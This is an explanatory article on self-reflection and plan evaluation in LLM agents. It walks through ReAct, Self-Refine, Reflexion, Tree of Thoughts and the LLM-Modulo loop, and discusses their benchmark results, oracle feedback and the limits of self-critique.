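# Self-reflection and plan evaluation in LLM agents, and whether they work beyond single-agent static tasks

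## What are plan evaluation and self-reflection in an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives a description of what happened, and chooses again until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Many agents also criticise their own plans before carrying them out, rewrite their drafts, or, after a failure, write down what to do differently. Plan evaluation means judging an intended sequence of steps towards a goal. Self-reflection is a broader and looser term for any case in which a model assesses its own output or behaviour. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, made the practice popular. Most experiments with such methods use a single agent in an environment that changes only when the agent acts, so it is unclear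 how well the methods work in other settings.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) divides an agent into the LLM and a harness, the ordinary code around it that writes the prompts, calls tools, stores what has happened and runs the loop. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it should take into account has to be in the prompt. The harness can call the same model once to generate a plan and again, with a different prompt, to evaluate that plan. Researchers call this self-reflection, though the textbook leaves open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

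### The agent loop in a simulated house

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated household that an agent explores by reading short descriptions and issuing text commands. The tasks are chores such as washing an object and putting it away, or looking at something under a lamp. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which uses the same simulator, lists ten commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. The agent sees only its present location and the effect of its last command. It can't see what is in a drawer until it opens it, and a failed command usually returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

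*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows two attempts at one of these chores by an agent that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, in a room with two desks and other places to look, including drawers and shelves. The agent first wrote a plan to find and take a mug, then find and use a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, came to desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp, and took the mug. Then it wrote that it needed to find a lamp and tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened. It moved to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found a lamp there, and tried twice to switch it on. The attempt failed.

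A trial is one complete attempt of this kind, from the starting state to success, failure or a step limit. The trajectory is the record of what the agent did and observed during the trial. After the failure, the model received the trajectory and wrote a reflection, a short text stating that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first next time. A reset then returned the room to its starting state, and the harness put the reflection into the prompt for the next trial. This time the agent completed the task in three commands by going straight to desk 1, taking the mug and turning on the lamp.

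The agent failed because it overlooked a lamp on one desk and hallucinated a lamp on the other. The reflection instead blamed the order of the search, which had done no harm, since the agent took the mug first again in the successful trial. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which was still correct because the reset had put the lamp back in the same place.

### ReAct: writing reasoning between actions

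The written thoughts in those two trials follow a format called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, on which much of the later work builds. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the ordinary loop, in which the agent receives an observation oₜ at step t and chooses an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) contains every observation and action so far. ReAct enlarges the set of actions that the world allows, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An item from L is called a thought. It doesn't affect the world or produce an observation. It is only added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought. A thought can therefore help only by changing which actions the model chooses afterwards.

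The agent can use a thought to split a goal into smaller ones, recall that desk lamps tend to stand on desks, note which part of the job it has finished, or change the plan after a surprise. Yao and colleagues did no new training to get this behaviour in their main set-up. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few worked examples in which a person had written thoughts between the actions. When the agent had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, it wrote a thought before every action. Household chores can take dozens of actions, so for those the model chose when to write one.

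An agent that only acts has nowhere to record that it has finished one subgoal and should start the next. A model that only reasons, as in chain of thought, doesn't look anything up, so it can't check its premises against outside information. ReAct combines the two, so the agent can reason about what to search for and use the results to correct its reasoning.

The loop has no separate check on what the model writes, however. When the agent at desk 2 wrote that it had found a lamp, that sentence entered the context alongside the simulator's descriptions, and the agent based its next two commands on it. Self-assessment methods add an evaluator to the loop, which is anything that scores a plan or a trial. It can be a rule, a test suite, a known answer or another call to a language model.

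### Three moments for self-assessment

An agent can first evaluate its plan before it has done anything. Shridhar and colleagues describe how a person does this. Someone whom a friend has asked for a sliced apple can mentally run through the steps (find the apple, wash it, find a knife, slice) and notice that washing should come before slicing, without having seen the kitchen. Tree of Thoughts is a method that does something similar in software. Van Duijn and colleagues explain it with a puzzle in which the goal is to reach 24 from four numbers by arithmetic. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The harness prompts the model for several possible first steps, uses a separate prompt to have it rate how promising each one looks, continues from the better ones and backs out of dead ends. Judging a plan in advance requires only computation, which makes it attractive wherever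 mistakes have serious consequences. But the model can use only the information it learned in training or has in its prompt. That is enough for the number puzzle, but not for working out which drawer in an unfamiliar house holds the mug.

An agent can also assess itself during an attempt by writing a draft, critiquing it, and revising it. In Self-Refine, one model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision. This procedure suits text because a bad paragraph is easy to replace. Actions are harder to undo. Once an agent has sliced an apple, for example, it can change only the rest of the plan.

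The agent can also make its assessment after the attempt is over, as in the mug example. It then has a full trajectory and usually some sign of how the trial ended, which is far better evidence than it had at the start. It still has to work out which of its many actions caused the failure, a problem known as credit assignment. When including the reflection in the prompt improves later trials without changing the model's weights, researchers call this verbal reinforcement. To benefit, the agent needs another try at a task similar enough for the lesson to apply.

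### Where the feedback comes from

The same correction procedure can use very different feedback. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes correction as three functions. A language model turns an input x into an output ŷ. A critic takes x and ŷ and returns feedback c, which is either a number or text. A refiner takes x, ŷ and c and returns a new output. Numbers make candidates easy to rank but give little information about what to repair, while text can point to the fault. A single LLM can perform all three functions, or the critic can come from another source.

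Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term intrinsic self-correction for cases where a model does every step itself, with no new information from outside. They ask why a model that can recognise the better answer would not give it in the first place. One possible reason is that checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, and *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey, acknowledges that this is true of some tasks. A second model used as a critic may notice errors that the first keeps making, though it can also make different errors.

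Feedback from the environment, such as an error message from a compiler, a page from a search or the words "Nothing happens", gives the agent information that it did not generate itself. This feedback often has little detail. ALFWorld, for example, can signal that a task is complete, but not why a task is incomplete.

A sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong solution, is better still. If it also never rejects a correct one, it is complete. A few lines of code can be a sound and complete verifier for the Game of 24, since they only need to check that the solution uses each number once and that the result is 24. Most evaluators don't meet this standard. When Shinn and colleagues had a model write tests for its own programs, they noted that lax tests can pass a faulty program (a false positive) and mistaken tests can fail a correct one (a false negative). They consider false positives worse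 in their design because the agent stops and submits the faulty program, whereas after a false negative it may still identify the test as wrong.

Feedback can also come from a known answer. This oracle feedback uses the correct answer, for example by comparing a proposal with it, whereas a verifier can check a proposal without having a solution. Benchmarks come with correct answers, but people with a real question do not have them. As Huang and colleagues point out, someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model.

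An oracle can raise a method's score even if the model never sees the answer. In several experiments the harness used the oracle only to decide when to stop, so only wrong answers went through another round. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a round of self-critique corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong. The score falls to 76 without an oracle, but rises to 84 if an oracle exempts the correct answers from revision. If p is the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that the critique corrects, and b the share of correct answers that it makes wrong, accuracy after the round is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r. Self-critique therefore helps only if (1 − p)r is larger than pb. The oracle sets b to zero, so the round cannot lower accuracy. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* criticizes one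 early method, RCI Prompting, for using an oracle in this way.

The source of a method's feedback is therefore more informative than its name. In Reflexion, for example, the evaluator was a hand-written rule or a language model for household tasks, a comparison with the known answer for question answering, and a set of tests written by the model for programming. These evaluators give quite different amounts of help, so a good score with one is weak evidence about the others.

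### Static, dynamic and multi-agent settings

Experiments also differ in their environments. In *Intelligent Agents*, a set of university lecture notes, Payne (2013) calls an environment static if only the agent's own actions change it, and dynamic if other processes operate on it. For an agent to learn from one trial to the next, the rules must also stay the same between trials, or a lesson from one trial may be false in the next. A static environment can still contain things the agent doesn't know about. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent may open a drawer and find a mug that was there from the start.

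A setting is multi-agent if two or more agents act in the same world and affect each other's results. A shared world can still be called static if nothing in it changes except through the agents' actions, so single-agent and multi-agent settings both come in static and dynamic forms. This is more useful than following Payne, who counts the presence of other agents as one reason why a world may be dynamic. Taken literally, that would make every shared world dynamic.

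| | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Finding a mug and a lamp in a room where objects stay put until the agent moves them | Chess without a clock, where the board changes only when a player moves |
| Dynamic | Heating a greenhouse while the weather changes | Driving a taxi in traffic, among other drivers and sudden rain |

The note about the lamp shows why the difference matters for reflection. If something moves the lamp between trials, an agent that follows the note will go to the wrong desk. If a second agent wants the lamp too, the note may be right about the place but useless because the other agent has already taken it.

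Several models commenting on one answer do not make a setting multi-agent, although terms in the literature such as "multi-agent debate" suggest that they do. In Huang and colleagues' version of this debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a school mathematics problem, read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds. The copies influence each other's text, but the problem and its correct answer stay the same whatever they write. Unlike chess, which requires an opponent, the task would be the same for one copy working alone.

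## How do Self-Refine and Reflexion work, and what did their first tests show?

Self-Refine and Reflexion both appeared in March 2023. Each prompts a language model in a loop without changing its weights, and each was designed for a single agent working on its own task. Self-Refine revises an output before submitting it, while Reflexion assesses an attempt after it has failed. The scores below all come from the first tests, which date from 2023 and used models such as GPT-3, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

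### Self-Refine: draft, feedback, revision

Self-Refine calls one model, M, with three different prompts. The generation prompt p_gen asks for a first draft, the feedback prompt p_fb asks for a critique of the draft, and the refinement prompt p_refine asks for a better version. If x is the input and ‖ means joining texts end to end, the steps are:

- Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- Feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
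- Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

The last line contains the accumulated history. Self-Refine shows the model every earlier draft and critique, not just the latest of each, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake it has already corrected. The prompt therefore grows with each round.

One of the developers' examples is a short program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model's feedback is that the program is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better. The revised program uses the formula. The developers wanted all feedback to be like this: specific, meaning that it points to particular parts of the output, and actionable, meaning that it proposes a concrete change. They included examples of such feedback in the prompts.

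A stopping rule, stop(fbₜ, t), ends the loop either after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback includes a sign that the output is good enough, such as a high score. The tests allowed at most four rounds. A revision can improve one quality but worsen another. A revised acronym, for example, might be easier to pronounce but less related to the title. For some tasks, the model therefore also scored each version on several qualities to help the harness choose between them.

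The loop's only inputs from outside the model are the task and the worked examples. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers instead of when it trains. A run with three revisions needs at least seven calls to the model, while an ordinary answer needs one.

### Self-Refine's results on seven tasks

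The developers chose seven tasks. Three were about writing: replying in a conversation, rewriting a review so that its sentiment is reversed, and inventing an acronym for a title. In a fourth, constrained generation, the model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. Two were about code: making a program faster, and making it more readable. The last was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. These are the GPT-4 results:

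| Task | What the number measures | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | Share of comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Share of comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | Share of comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code readability | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | Coverage of the given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
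| Code optimisation | Share of programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | Share of problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two dialogue numbers are shares of the same set of comparisons and add up to 100, so they don't mean that a score tripled. A judge saw the draft beside the revision and preferred the revision about three times out of four, which doesn't show how much better the revision was. The judge was often GPT-4 itself. The developers also had people make blind comparisons on a subset of the outputs, and reported that GPT-4's preferences correlated with the human ones at 71% on dialogue, 68% on acronyms and 82% on sentiment. For code readability, GPT-4 decided which variable names were suitable.

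Constrained generation is easier to score because a program can count the required concepts. GPT-4's coverage rose from 15 to 45, but ChatGPT started at 44 and GPT-3.5 at 28, so the strongest model wrote the worst first drafts. This suggests that the first prompt had not made the task clear. Huang and colleagues later showed that a fuller first prompt removed the benefit of self-correction on this task.

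Self-Refine barely improved math scores. GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1% on GSM8K, which is about three more correct answers out of 1,319. ChatGPT also gained 0.2 points, from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-3.5 gained nothing. The developers thought the models approved wrong solutions because these can look consistent from line to line. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

About 25 of every 100 first answers from ChatGPT were wrong, but when it checked its own answers, it flagged at most 6 in 100. Even if every flagged answer was wrong, it missed at least 19 of the 25 errors, or about three quarters. The loop therefore mostly returned the first draft, which explains why the score neither rose nor fell. The gains in mathematics were much larger, at five per cent or more, when an external source indicated that an answer was wrong, so the models could fix some of their mistakes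 but mostly failed to detect them.

On the other tasks, a reader can often spot a problem, such as a missing concept or a dull reply, just by looking at the draft. But to find a wrong step in a calculation, the model has to redo much of the calculation, with the same weaknesses that led to the error.

### How much does the feedback matter?

A second draft might be better simply because the model tried again. To test this, the developers compared their specific feedback with generic feedback, which gave no details, and with no feedback, where the model was only asked to revise.

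| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronym generation, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback gave the best results on every task, but its advantage varied widely. Sentiment reversal depended on specific feedback. In code optimisation, ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9. Revising without feedback added about one point, generic feedback about two, and specific feedback between three and four. For acronyms, generic feedback was nearly as good as specific feedback. The experiment supports the claim that the content of the critique matters, but it also shows that some of Self-Refine's benefit doesn't require diagnosing what is wrong with the draft.

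In another check, ChatGPT wrote four separate drafts without feedback, and people still preferred Self-Refine's output to all four. This makes it less likely that the method works only by producing more drafts, at least for tasks where quality is a matter of preference.

More rounds of revision improved the scores, but the gains shrank. Averaged over the three models, coverage in constrained generation rose from 29.0 in the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three revisions. Code optimisation gained most from the first revision, rising from 22.0 to 27.0, then to 27.9 and 28.8.

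The Self-Refine paper also reports a manual review of 70 examples from code optimisation and mathematics, half successes and half failures. In the failures, the feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6%. This agrees with the mathematics result. The critique was the weak part of the loop, and the revision was fairly dependable once the critique was right.

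### Reflexion: notes that survive the reset

Reflexion applies the idea to whole trials, so it can work on tasks in which an agent acts as well as on pieces of text. Shinn and colleagues divide the system into an actor Mₐ, an evaluator Mₑ and a self-reflection model Mₛᵣ. The actor, for instance a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and the evaluator scores the trajectory. The self-reflection model is a language model that takes the trajectory, the score and the earlier notes as input and writes a new note. The notes are stored in a memory, mem, which is included in the actor's prompt on the next trial.

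The procedure runs as follows, with t as the number of the trial, τₜ as its trajectory, and Ω as the largest number of notes that the memory can hold:

1. Set t = 0 and start with an empty mem.
2. The actor attempts the task with mem in its prompt and produces τₜ.
3. The evaluator computes a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ).
4. If τₜ passes, or if no trials remain, stop.
5. The self-reflection model writes a note, srₜ, from τₜ, rₜ and mem.
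6. Add srₜ to mem. If mem now holds more than Ω notes, drop the oldest.
7. Reset the world, add 1 to t, and return to step 2.

The published pseudocode has a slip in its stopping condition. The loop continues while the evaluator has not passed the trial "or" while trials remain. Read literally, this means an agent that had succeeded would keep going until its trials ran out, and one that never succeeded would never stop. The text makes clear that the loop should continue only while both conditions hold.

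Shinn and colleagues present this as a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system changes its behaviour in response to rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights over many samples. In Reflexion, the policy is the fixed model plus its memory, mem, so only the text in memory can change between trials. A score of "fail" gives very little information about what to change, and the note is meant to turn it into a direction for improvement. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to succeed, because it depends on how well the model can assess itself.

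Shinn and colleagues usually limited the memory to between one and three notes (Ω), because models at the time could accept only short prompts. Agents kept up to three notes for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. Models now accept much longer prompts, but some implementations have kept the limit. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent that keeps at most three notes.

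### The mug and the desk lamp, through the algorithm

In the mug-and-lamp task, τ₀ is the failed first trial, which the actor began with an empty memory. According to the note sr₀, the actor failed because it searched in the wrong order, and the lamp was on desk 1. With sr₀ in its prompt at t = 1, the actor succeeded, and the loop stopped at step 4.

Shinn and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that the same agent, with its memory switched off, solved this task on its sixth trial. The note may therefore have saved four trials, but with only one run in each condition, the difference could be luck.

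The note's faulty diagnosis was probably copied from an example in the prompt. The prompt gives the self-reflection model two worked examples of good notes. In one, an agent has to look at a bowl under a desk lamp, in a room with exactly the same furniture as the room in the mug task. According to the example's note, the agent should have looked for the lamp before the bowl, the lamp was on desk 1, and the plan is to go there first. The mug note is almost identical, with "mug" in place of "bowl".

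The lesson in the example, to look for the lamp first, is mistaken, because the agent in the bowl task had already done that. It switched the lamp on, then picked up the bowl from the other desk but never brought it to the lamp. In the mug task, the model seems to have copied this lesson along with the example's style. It may even have copied the useful part, the lamp's location, since the lamp was on desk 1 in both rooms, but it could also have read the location in the failed trajectory.

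Shinn and colleagues' own explanations of the failure also differ somewhat, which shows how hard it can be to diagnose even a short trajectory. Their discussion uses it as an example of hallucination, which they define as repeating an action that gets the same response, while the caption beneath the transcript attributes it to inefficient planning.

### ALFWorld: 130 of 134 household tasks

Shinn and colleagues ran the full set of household tasks in 134 ALFWorld environments, with GPT-3 as the model and ReAct as the actor. ALFWorld has no signal for when an agent is stuck, so the evaluator included a hand-written rule that ended the trial and called for a reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. They also tried having a language model decide when to reflect, but the main result comes from the rule.

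Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials. The baseline was a ReAct agent that also got a reset and a new trial whenever the rule fired, but wrote no notes. In Shinn and colleagues' published code, a single setting creates this baseline by turning the memory off. In the first version of the paper, the agent without reflection solved 63% of the tasks (about 84) in its first trial and 75% (about 100) after all its retries. Retrying alone therefore recovered about 16 of the 50 initial failures, while Reflexion recovered about 46.

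These figures are cumulative. A task counted as solved once the agent completed it in any trial, and the agent did not retry solved tasks, so the score could only rise. The figures measure how often an agent succeeds within 12 attempts in the same room, not how reliable it is on a given attempt.

Shinn and colleagues saw two ways the notes helped. An agent could identify an early mistake, such as believing it held an object it had never picked up, and choose another action next time. It could also remember where it had already looked, and so search a room thoroughly over several trials. The results fit this description, with a large jump between the first two trials and a slow rise over the rest. The ReAct baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and still hallucinated in 22% of tasks. In the first version of the paper, all four tasks that Reflexion never solved were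 also cases of hallucination.

The baseline was a good choice because it separated the effect of the notes from the effect of extra attempts. But the test was one run with one model, and later results have been less consistent. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), for example, Reflexion did better than retrying without memory when the model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-5.4 nano, but worse when it was GLM-4.7-FlashX.

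### HotPotQA: questions with a gold answer

HotPotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Shinn and colleagues gave a ReAct agent a sample of 100 questions and a tool for searching Wikipedia. After each attempt, the evaluator reported whether the agent's answer exactly matched the known correct one. A wrong answer led to a reflection and another trial.

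In the first version of the experiment, the ReAct baseline answered 34 questions correctly on the first trial and the Reflexion agent answered 32. After seven trials, Reflexion had reached 54, while the baseline was still at 34 despite retrying.

In a variant without searching, the agent received the relevant passages with the question and only had to reason about them step by step. It got 61% right at first, and Reflexion raised this by 14 points. Shinn and colleagues also used this variant to test whether showing the agent its previous attempt was enough without a written reflection. Showing the attempt helped, and adding a reflection brought a further 8 points. This is some of the better evidence in the paper for written reflections, because the agents with and without them were both told that they had failed and could both see their previous attempt.

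Comparing the agent's answer with the gold answer can reveal the correct one when a question has only two candidates, because ruling out one leaves the other. One question asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent first credits Craig with six bands and Doherty with seven, and answers Doherty, which the evaluator marks as incorrect. On the second trial, the agent credits both with seven bands but concludes that Craig has been in more. This answer is marked correct, though nothing in the agent's reasoning supports it. Huang and colleagues count Reflexion among the methods whose gains relied on oracle feedback.

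In another published example, the agent corrects its answer after a reflection that gives poor advice. It is asked which role in the comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. The agent first looks up Gorden Kaye, who starred in the comedy but is not in the film's cast list, and answers with his role. On the next trial it looks up Sam Kelly, who was in both, and answers correctly. In the reflection printed with these two trials, the agent writes that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had already done in the failed trial. It is hard to see how that advice could have led to the right answer. The agent more likely succeeded because it knew its first answer was wrong and had another attempt.

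### Programming: tests that the model writes itself

In Reflexion's programming experiments, the evaluator had no access to the correct answer. GPT-4 received a description of a function, wrote tests for it, and then wrote the function. The harness discarded tests that were not valid code and kept up to six. It ran the function against them, and if any failed, the model wrote a reflection and tried again. Only the final program was run on the benchmark's hidden tests, so the scores are comparable with those of a model that submits one program, although Reflexion used many more calls.

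| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetcodeHard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems. LeetcodeHard, which Shinn and colleagues assembled, has 40 difficult problems, so its doubled score means six solved problems instead of three. Reflexion became famous for its Python result on HumanEval, where it beat the best published result by 11 points without any outside information about whether its programs were right.

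On MBPP in Python, the same method made GPT-4 slightly worse. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to the tests the model wrote for itself. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

These false positives explain why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but they don't fully explain why it fell below the baseline. When a wrong first program passes the tests, Reflexion submits it, but GPT-4 alone would have submitted it too. To score lower than GPT-4 alone, Reflexion has to replace correct programs with wrong ones, which can happen when correct programs fail the tests. Of the MBPP programs that failed the self-written tests, 59% were correct, against 40% on HumanEval, and the model then tried to repair these correct programs. The Rust version of MBPP also suggests that false positives were not the only cause, since about 16% of the programs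 that passed the tests there were wrong too, yet the score rose by 4.5 points. Chance differences between runs may also account for part of the fall.

Shinn and colleagues name further limits of this kind of evaluator. A test states which output a function should give for a certain input, but for some functions nobody can predict that output. These include functions that produce random results, depend on the hardware, call outside services, or run several processes at once.

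### What happens without the tests or without the reflections?

The paper's most informative experiment tested the method without its tests, its reflections, or both. It used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Self-written tests | Reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

When the model wrote reflections but had no tests, it did worse than if it had submitted its first program. It could not tell whether a program was already correct, so it went through every round of revision and damaged some correct programs. When it was shown which tests had failed but wrote no reflections, its score was the same as for its first programs. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the model needed to put the cause of the failure into words before it could use the test results. They take this as evidence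 against debugging hard programs by blind trial and error.

The result without tests matters more for self-reflection in general, because it suggests that reflecting is harmful when the agent has no reliable way to tell whether it has failed. This agrees with Self-Refine's result in mathematics, although the problem was different. There, ChatGPT approved nearly everything and so changed nothing, whereas GPT-4 in this experiment had to keep revising and made its output worse.

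However, the test used only 50 problems, so the scores of 52, 60 and 68% differ by just four problems at each step. The standard error of a 60% score on a sample this size is about 7 points, nearly as large as each 8-point step. The pattern is plausible and fits the other results, but one run on 50 problems is not enough to establish it.

### Tasks and models without any gain

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful reflections. By then, the baseline's success rate had risen from 33% to 34% and Reflexion's from 33% to 35%, which put Reflexion one successful purchase ahead.

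In the first version of the paper, they attributed this to the shop's search engine, because success depended on what it returned and better planning could not change that. In the final version, they attributed it to the agent instead, and concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that demand a lot of variety and exploration. In ALFWorld, the agent's observations show what it can try next. In WebShop, the agent has to invent a search query that is really different from the last one, and a note that the last query was bad doesn't supply a better one. Shinn and colleagues also warn more generally that an agent can get stuck on a mediocre strategy, since each note starts from what it has already tried.

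Weak models gained nothing either. Starchat-beta, a small open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Self-Refine also failed with Vicuna-13B, another small open model from 2023. The model often couldn't write feedback in the required format, and even when the developers supplied good feedback, it tended to repeat its earlier output or make up a conversation. Shinn and colleagues inferred that only larger, stronger models can correct themselves, and expected Reflexion to improve as models did. But better models also make fewer obvious mistakes, and the rest may be harder for them to notice. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the Self-Refine tests, and in mathematics it gained no more than ChatGPT.

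## How can an agent judge a plan before carrying it out?

A Reflexion agent finds out that its approach is bad by trying it and failing. To recognise a bad plan before acting, an agent needs a definition of a good plan and an evaluator that can apply that definition.

### What makes a plan good?

Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has an exact definition of a valid plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) describes a planning task as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of states that count as success. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is impossible in s. A plan is executable if each action is possible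 in the state produced by the actions before it. It is valid if it is executable and ends in a state in G.

A plan can appear to reach the goal without being executable. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) gives the example of a plan that puts a candle into a gift basket without first opening the basket. The candle seems to end up in the right place, but no robot could carry out the plan. An evaluator that only compares the final state with the goal would miss this error.

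A good plan also has to respect constraints. Some are preconditions of a single action. In one of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tasks, for example, a server can take on more traffic only while its load is below its capacity. Other constraints, such as a budget or a deadline, apply to the whole plan. Finally, the plan has to be acceptably short. A valid plan of length L gets a score of L*/L, where L* is the length of the shortest valid plan, so a plan that takes ten steps where eight would do scores 0.8. In practice, the money, time or risk a plan involves can matter too.

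Sometimes no valid plan exists, and the agent should report this instead of acting. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models detected the problem in only 32 of 360 runs on impossible tasks.

Many tasks, such as answering a question by searching the web, have no formal description, so the criteria for judging a plan are looser. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, propose a Goal-Plan-Action framework, in which an ideal plan splits the goal into as few workable subtasks as possible, chooses the most suitable available tool for each, and has the right level of detail. Two careful people are much more likely to disagree about whether a plan meets this standard than about whether it meets the formal definition.

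### Critics, plan checkers and simulators

The easiest evaluator to set up is a model that acts as a critic. It can assess plans for any task that someone can describe in words, but nothing guarantees that its verdict is right.

A formal plan checker can guarantee a correct verdict on whether a plan is valid, but it needs more preparation. Someone first has to describe the task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), including the preconditions and effects of every action. VAL, the standard checker, then goes through the plan from the initial state, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects, and compares the final state with the goal. VAL is sound and complete as long as the description is accurate, but if the description doesn't say that a door is locked, VAL will accept a plan that goes through it.

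Writing such rules can take fairly little work. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for simulated household chores, uses about 250 lines of handwritten rules. For each verb, such as "open", they list what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. The checker makes no calls to a language model, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

An agent can test a plan in a simulator, which runs it in a model of the world and shows the result. The simulator in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* continues after an impossible action and logs the error, so a single run shows every violated precondition and the share of the goal conditions that the plan met. A learned world model instead predicts each next state, but its predictions can be wrong, and an early error affects every later prediction. Both methods also rely on the world staying as predicted until the agent acts. If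 it doesn't, the agent has to plan again.

### Tree of Thoughts, step by step

An evaluator can also guide the agent while it is still building the plan, as in Tree of Thoughts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues adapted this search to planning as follows:

1. Start with an empty plan.
2. For every partial plan still under consideration, the model proposes three continuations of one to three actions each.
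3. In a separate call, the model scores the extended plans from 0 to 10.
4. The harness keeps the two best and discards the rest.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the search has gone through six rounds.
6. The model completes the best partial plan.

The search considers three candidates in the first round and six in each of the next five, or 33 in all. Because it keeps two candidates each time, one misleading score doesn't necessarily ruin the plan.

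On 40 solvable tasks, this search did worse than asking for a plan directly with three of the four models. GPT-4o fell from 57.5% to 42.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 45% to 35%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 25% to 15%, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 12.5% to 17.5%. The search used about 22 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the direct request. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step before answering used only about three times as many as the direct request and raised its score to 77.5%. With only 40 tasks, none of these score differences is statistically reliable, but the results give no evidence that the search justifies its extra tokens.

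One likely reason is that partial plans are hard to score. A reader can check a finished plan by following its steps. To score an unfinished plan, the model has to judge whether the goal is still reachable, which depends on steps not yet written. The search also had no outside check on its actions, so a partial plan with an impossible step could get a high score and remain in the search until the end.

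### The LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo, a design from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, leaves the judging to programs outside the model. The loop has four steps:

1. The harness translates the task into a prompt.
2. The model proposes a complete plan.
3. One or more external verifiers check it. Each can cover a different criterion, for example one for preconditions and another for the budget.
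4. If all of them accept the plan, the harness outputs it. Otherwise it adds the plan and the objections to the prompt and returns to step 2, until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

If the verifiers are sound, every plan the loop returns meets the criteria they check, however unreliable the model is. A weak model can only slow the loop or make it end without a plan.

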